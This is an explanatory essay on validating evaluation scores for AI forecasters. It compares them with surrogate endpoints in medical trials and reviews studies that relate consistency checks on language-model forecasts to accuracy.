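Medical researchers developed this approach because they also often replace a slow outcome with a quick measurement. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier event or measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives high blood pressure as an accepted example. Lowering blood pressure brings no immediate benefit, but trials had shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new drug for high blood pressure only has to lower blood pressure.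 According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as a primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, explain why a correlation across patients is not enough to justify a surrogate. Patients with less dangerous disease tend to do well on both the surrogate and the final outcome, whatever treatment they receive. This produces a correlation even if a treatment's effect on the surrogate is unrelated to its effect on the outcome. They quote the statisticians Fleming and DeMets, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Drug development needs a correlation across trials, between the treatments' effects on the surrogate and their effects on the outcome.

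The main example is breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery. In some patients, no cancer remains at surgery, which doctors call a pathological complete response. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had a 56% lower rate of relapse and other serious events than those without (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably prevent more of these events. A treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on these events (95% interval 0 to 25%).

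Other surrogates pass both tests. For a different group of breast cancer patients, who received a targeted drug after surgery, the time they lived without the disease returning correlated at 0.90 with how long they lived overall. Treatment effects on disease-free time explained 85% of the variation in treatment effects on overall survival. Using this surrogate could roughly halve the time before researchers can analyse a trial.

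For an AI judge, the models correspond to patients, the alterations to treatments, the judge's score to the surrogate, and the later result to the final outcome. A system-level correlation is like the correlation across patients. Model strength is like having a less dangerous disease, since it helps with both measurements. To find out whether changes that raise the score will also improve forecasts, a developer needs the correlation across alterations.

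That correlation is informative only if the alterations differ in what they change. If they all add more training of the same general kind, they raise capability by different amounts, and capability confounds the correlation between changes just as it confounded the correlation between the original scores. A useful set would include some alterations aimed at soundness, some at style and some at factual knowledge.

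Decisions based on the surrogate can also distort the comparison. Doctors may give more aggressive treatment to patients without a complete response, which can cancel the survival difference the response would have predicted. Similarly, if a developer gives extra training to every version that a judge rates poorly, the later results partly reflect that training.

A correlation across treatments can also fail to hold for new treatments. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in survival effects across 10 trials, but only 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that more effective follow-up treatments may weaken such a link. They add that even a high correlation across trials doesn't establish that the surrogate is on the causal path to the outcome. In the terms used for judges, such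 a correlation supports a prediction claim about changes, but not the measurement claim. A prediction claim about changes is still more useful to a developer than one about levels.

### A consistency score for forecasters

One line of research on AI forecasters includes both a high correlation across models and an attempt to change the measured quality directly. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) aims to evaluate forecasts before the events resolve. It measures how consistent a model's forecasts are with one another, without needing labels. Language models helped write and check the questions, but the score is calculated from the forecasts by arithmetic, not assigned by an LLM judge. It still raises the same problem as a judge's score, because the researchers validated it by correlating each forecaster's average score with its later accuracy.

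The method asks a forecaster several logically related questions separately and checks whether the probabilities fit together. If a model gives a 50% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't, someone could bet against both forecasts and profit whatever happened. The main measure of inconsistency is the profit that such a bettor could guarantee. The researchers used ten checks, including:

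- **Negation:** the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same question should get the same probability.
- **Expected evidence:** the probability of an event should equal its average probability with and without some other event, weighted by how likely that other event is.
- **Conditional:** the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, should equal the probability that both happen.

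The researchers tested 15 forecasters, built from nine models with and without instructions to reason step by step. One set of questions came from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and another from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where higher is worse, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters made larger errors. They excluded any forecaster whose Brier score was worse than that of random guessing.

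| Measure (guaranteed-profit version) | Correlation with error, forecasting sites | Correlation with error, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Across all the checks, both sets of questions and a second measure of inconsistency, the correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.92. The last row gives the kind of baseline that a validation needs, the correlation between forecast error and the models' error rates on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Paleka and colleagues acknowledged that inconsistency correlates with forecast error partly because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. Only five of the ten checks correlated with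 forecast error more strongly than MMLU did on questions from the forecasting sites, and only four did on the news questions.

Some checks may do poorly because a forecaster can pass them with uninformative answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Answering this way fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. To pass that check, a forecaster must distinguish one event from another, which accuracy also requires.

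Greater capability does not always make forecasts more consistent either. On the news questions, o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues describe as one of the best reasoning models of the time, had an average violation of 0.06 over the ten checks, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model answering without step-by-step reasoning.

### How much MMLU could explain

Paleka and colleagues don't report a partial correlation between consistency and accuracy with MMLU held constant, and it can't be calculated exactly from their paper, which doesn't give the correlation between consistency and MMLU. But the published figures are enough to work out the lowest value the partial correlation could have. The following calculation is not theirs.

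On questions from the forecasting sites, the conditional check alone explains 0.92² = 84.6% of the variance in forecast error. MMLU alone explains 0.55² = 30.3% and leaves 69.7% unexplained. Using both can't explain less than the conditional check does alone, so adding the check to MMLU must explain at least another 84.6 − 30.3 = 54.4 percentage points. That is 78% of what MMLU left unexplained, and its square root is the smallest possible partial correlation:

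√((0.92² − 0.55²)/(1 − 0.55²)) = 0.88

The partial correlation would be at this minimum only if the check and MMLU correlated at about 0.60. For the news questions, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.65. Controlling for MMLU therefore can't remove the correlation, however strongly MMLU correlates with consistency.

The result depends on how well MMLU measures capability. MMLU is a single benchmark, and the researchers used scores for the best available approximation of each forecaster, not for the forecaster itself. Because the measure is noisy, controlling for it removes too little of capability's effect. If only half of the variance in the MMLU scores reflected the relevant capability, the minimum would fall from 0.88 to 0.78. At 40% it would be 0.61, and at about 36% it would reach zero.

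The correlation of 0.92 is also the highest of 40, from ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions. At most 14 forecasters remained after the exclusions, so chance could easily have inflated it. If ten checks all had a true correlation of 0.7 and their errors were independent, the highest observed correlation would typically be about 0.87. The conditional check's lower correlation of 0.71 on the news questions fits this explanation. But it was still one of the best checks there, so its success is unlikely to be entirely due to chance.

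Some common causes may not appear in MMLU scores. For example, step-by-step reasoning might make the same model both more accurate and more consistent. Six of the nine models appear twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

### Making one forecaster more consistent

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. They used the same model, GPT-4o mini, throughout and corrected its forecasts. For each question, their system generated a related question, asked the model for both forecasts and adjusted them until no bettor could guarantee a profit by betting against them. If the model gave an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, the corrected forecast for the event would be about 55%. The system could repeat this process on the corrected forecasts up to four times.

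These are the results for the news questions after four rounds. Lower figures are better in both columns.

| Correction applied | Violations of the conditional check | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.077 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced the inconsistency it targeted. Violations of the negation check, for instance, fell from 0.036 to 0.004. But accuracy improved with two of the corrections and worsened with the other two, and the researchers concluded that making the forecaster more consistent did not reliably improve its forecasts.

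The experiment did not target the conditional check, which had reached 0.92. Correcting for all ten checks would have taken 49 model calls per question in one round, and each further round multiplies that number. Repeated correction with conditional questions also produces expressions such as the probability of A given "B given C", which have no basis in probability theory. The disappointing result is therefore evidence about the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, and does not show whether forecasts that satisfied the conditional check would be more accurate.

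The untargeted check may even have tracked accuracy. Across the original forecaster and all 16 corrected versions, conditional violations correlate with the Brier score at 0.78, while negation violations correlate with it at −0.87. Paleka and colleagues don't report these correlations, but they can be calculated from their published results. They are weak evidence because the 16 versions come from only four kinds of correction, but they show why it is worth comparing changes as well as levels. Across different forecasters on the same news questions, the correlation for negation was also negative but much weaker, at −0.36.

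The negation correction may have done harm because models forecast reworded questions less well. In a later experiment, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on original questions and 0.176 on their opposites. Averaging a good forecast with a worse one makes the pair consistent but can make the good one less accurate.

The corrections also changed the forecasts without changing how the model reasoned about the world. If consistency predicts accuracy because both come from a coherent understanding of events, forcing the forecasts to agree with each other would raise the consistency score but leave that understanding unchanged.

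### Later experiments on consistency and accuracy

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, made a broader set of changes to one forecaster, the GPT-5.1 system with web search that produced those two Brier scores. They generated several related questions for each of 1,587 test questions. A smaller model they had trained on past outcomes then read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and produced new forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

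The table shows how this method, two reduced versions of it and three simpler methods changed the original forecaster's results. Partition violations occur when the probabilities of all possible alternatives don't add up to 1. Nesting violations occur when a narrower event, such as winning by at least 5%, gets a higher probability than a broader one, such as winning by at least 1%.

| Change to the forecaster | Brier score | Partition violations | Nesting violations |
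|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model, reasoning hidden | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes all violations | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 instructed to remove all violations | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Consistency and accuracy could each change without much change in the other. Rewarding consistency removed many more violations but made no significant difference to accuracy. Hiding the reasoning left consistency almost as high but lost most of the gain in accuracy. The two methods that removed every violation did little for accuracy or made it worse. The full method's gain in accuracy seems to have depended mainly on reading the reasoning behind the forecasts, not on making the numbers agree. It didn't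 require related questions either, since a version that read ten forecasts of the same question improved the Brier score almost as much, by 8.9%.

The paper's main comparisons cover ten changes, enough for a small version of the surrogate test. Changes in the Brier score correlate at 0.13 with changes in partition violations and at −0.05 with changes in nesting violations, though Yuan and colleagues don't calculate these correlations. With only ten changes, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from −0.54 to 0.70, so a substantial link is still possible. Several of the changes are also variants of one method, so the evidence is weaker than ten independent changes would provide. Neither this experiment nor the earlier one included an attempt to reduce violations of the conditional check.

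The reverse experiment had a clearer result. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. They rewarded the model for correct forecasts and for stated confidence that matched the outcomes, but not for consistency. Training made the model more accurate and better calibrated. It also made the model more consistent on long-term questions, as measured by the checks from Paleka and colleagues.

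The model's calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, so the training had changed more than one narrow skill. Training that improved the model's forecasting also made its forecasts more consistent, whereas the experiments that imposed consistency directly did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. A common cause of accuracy and consistency would produce these results.
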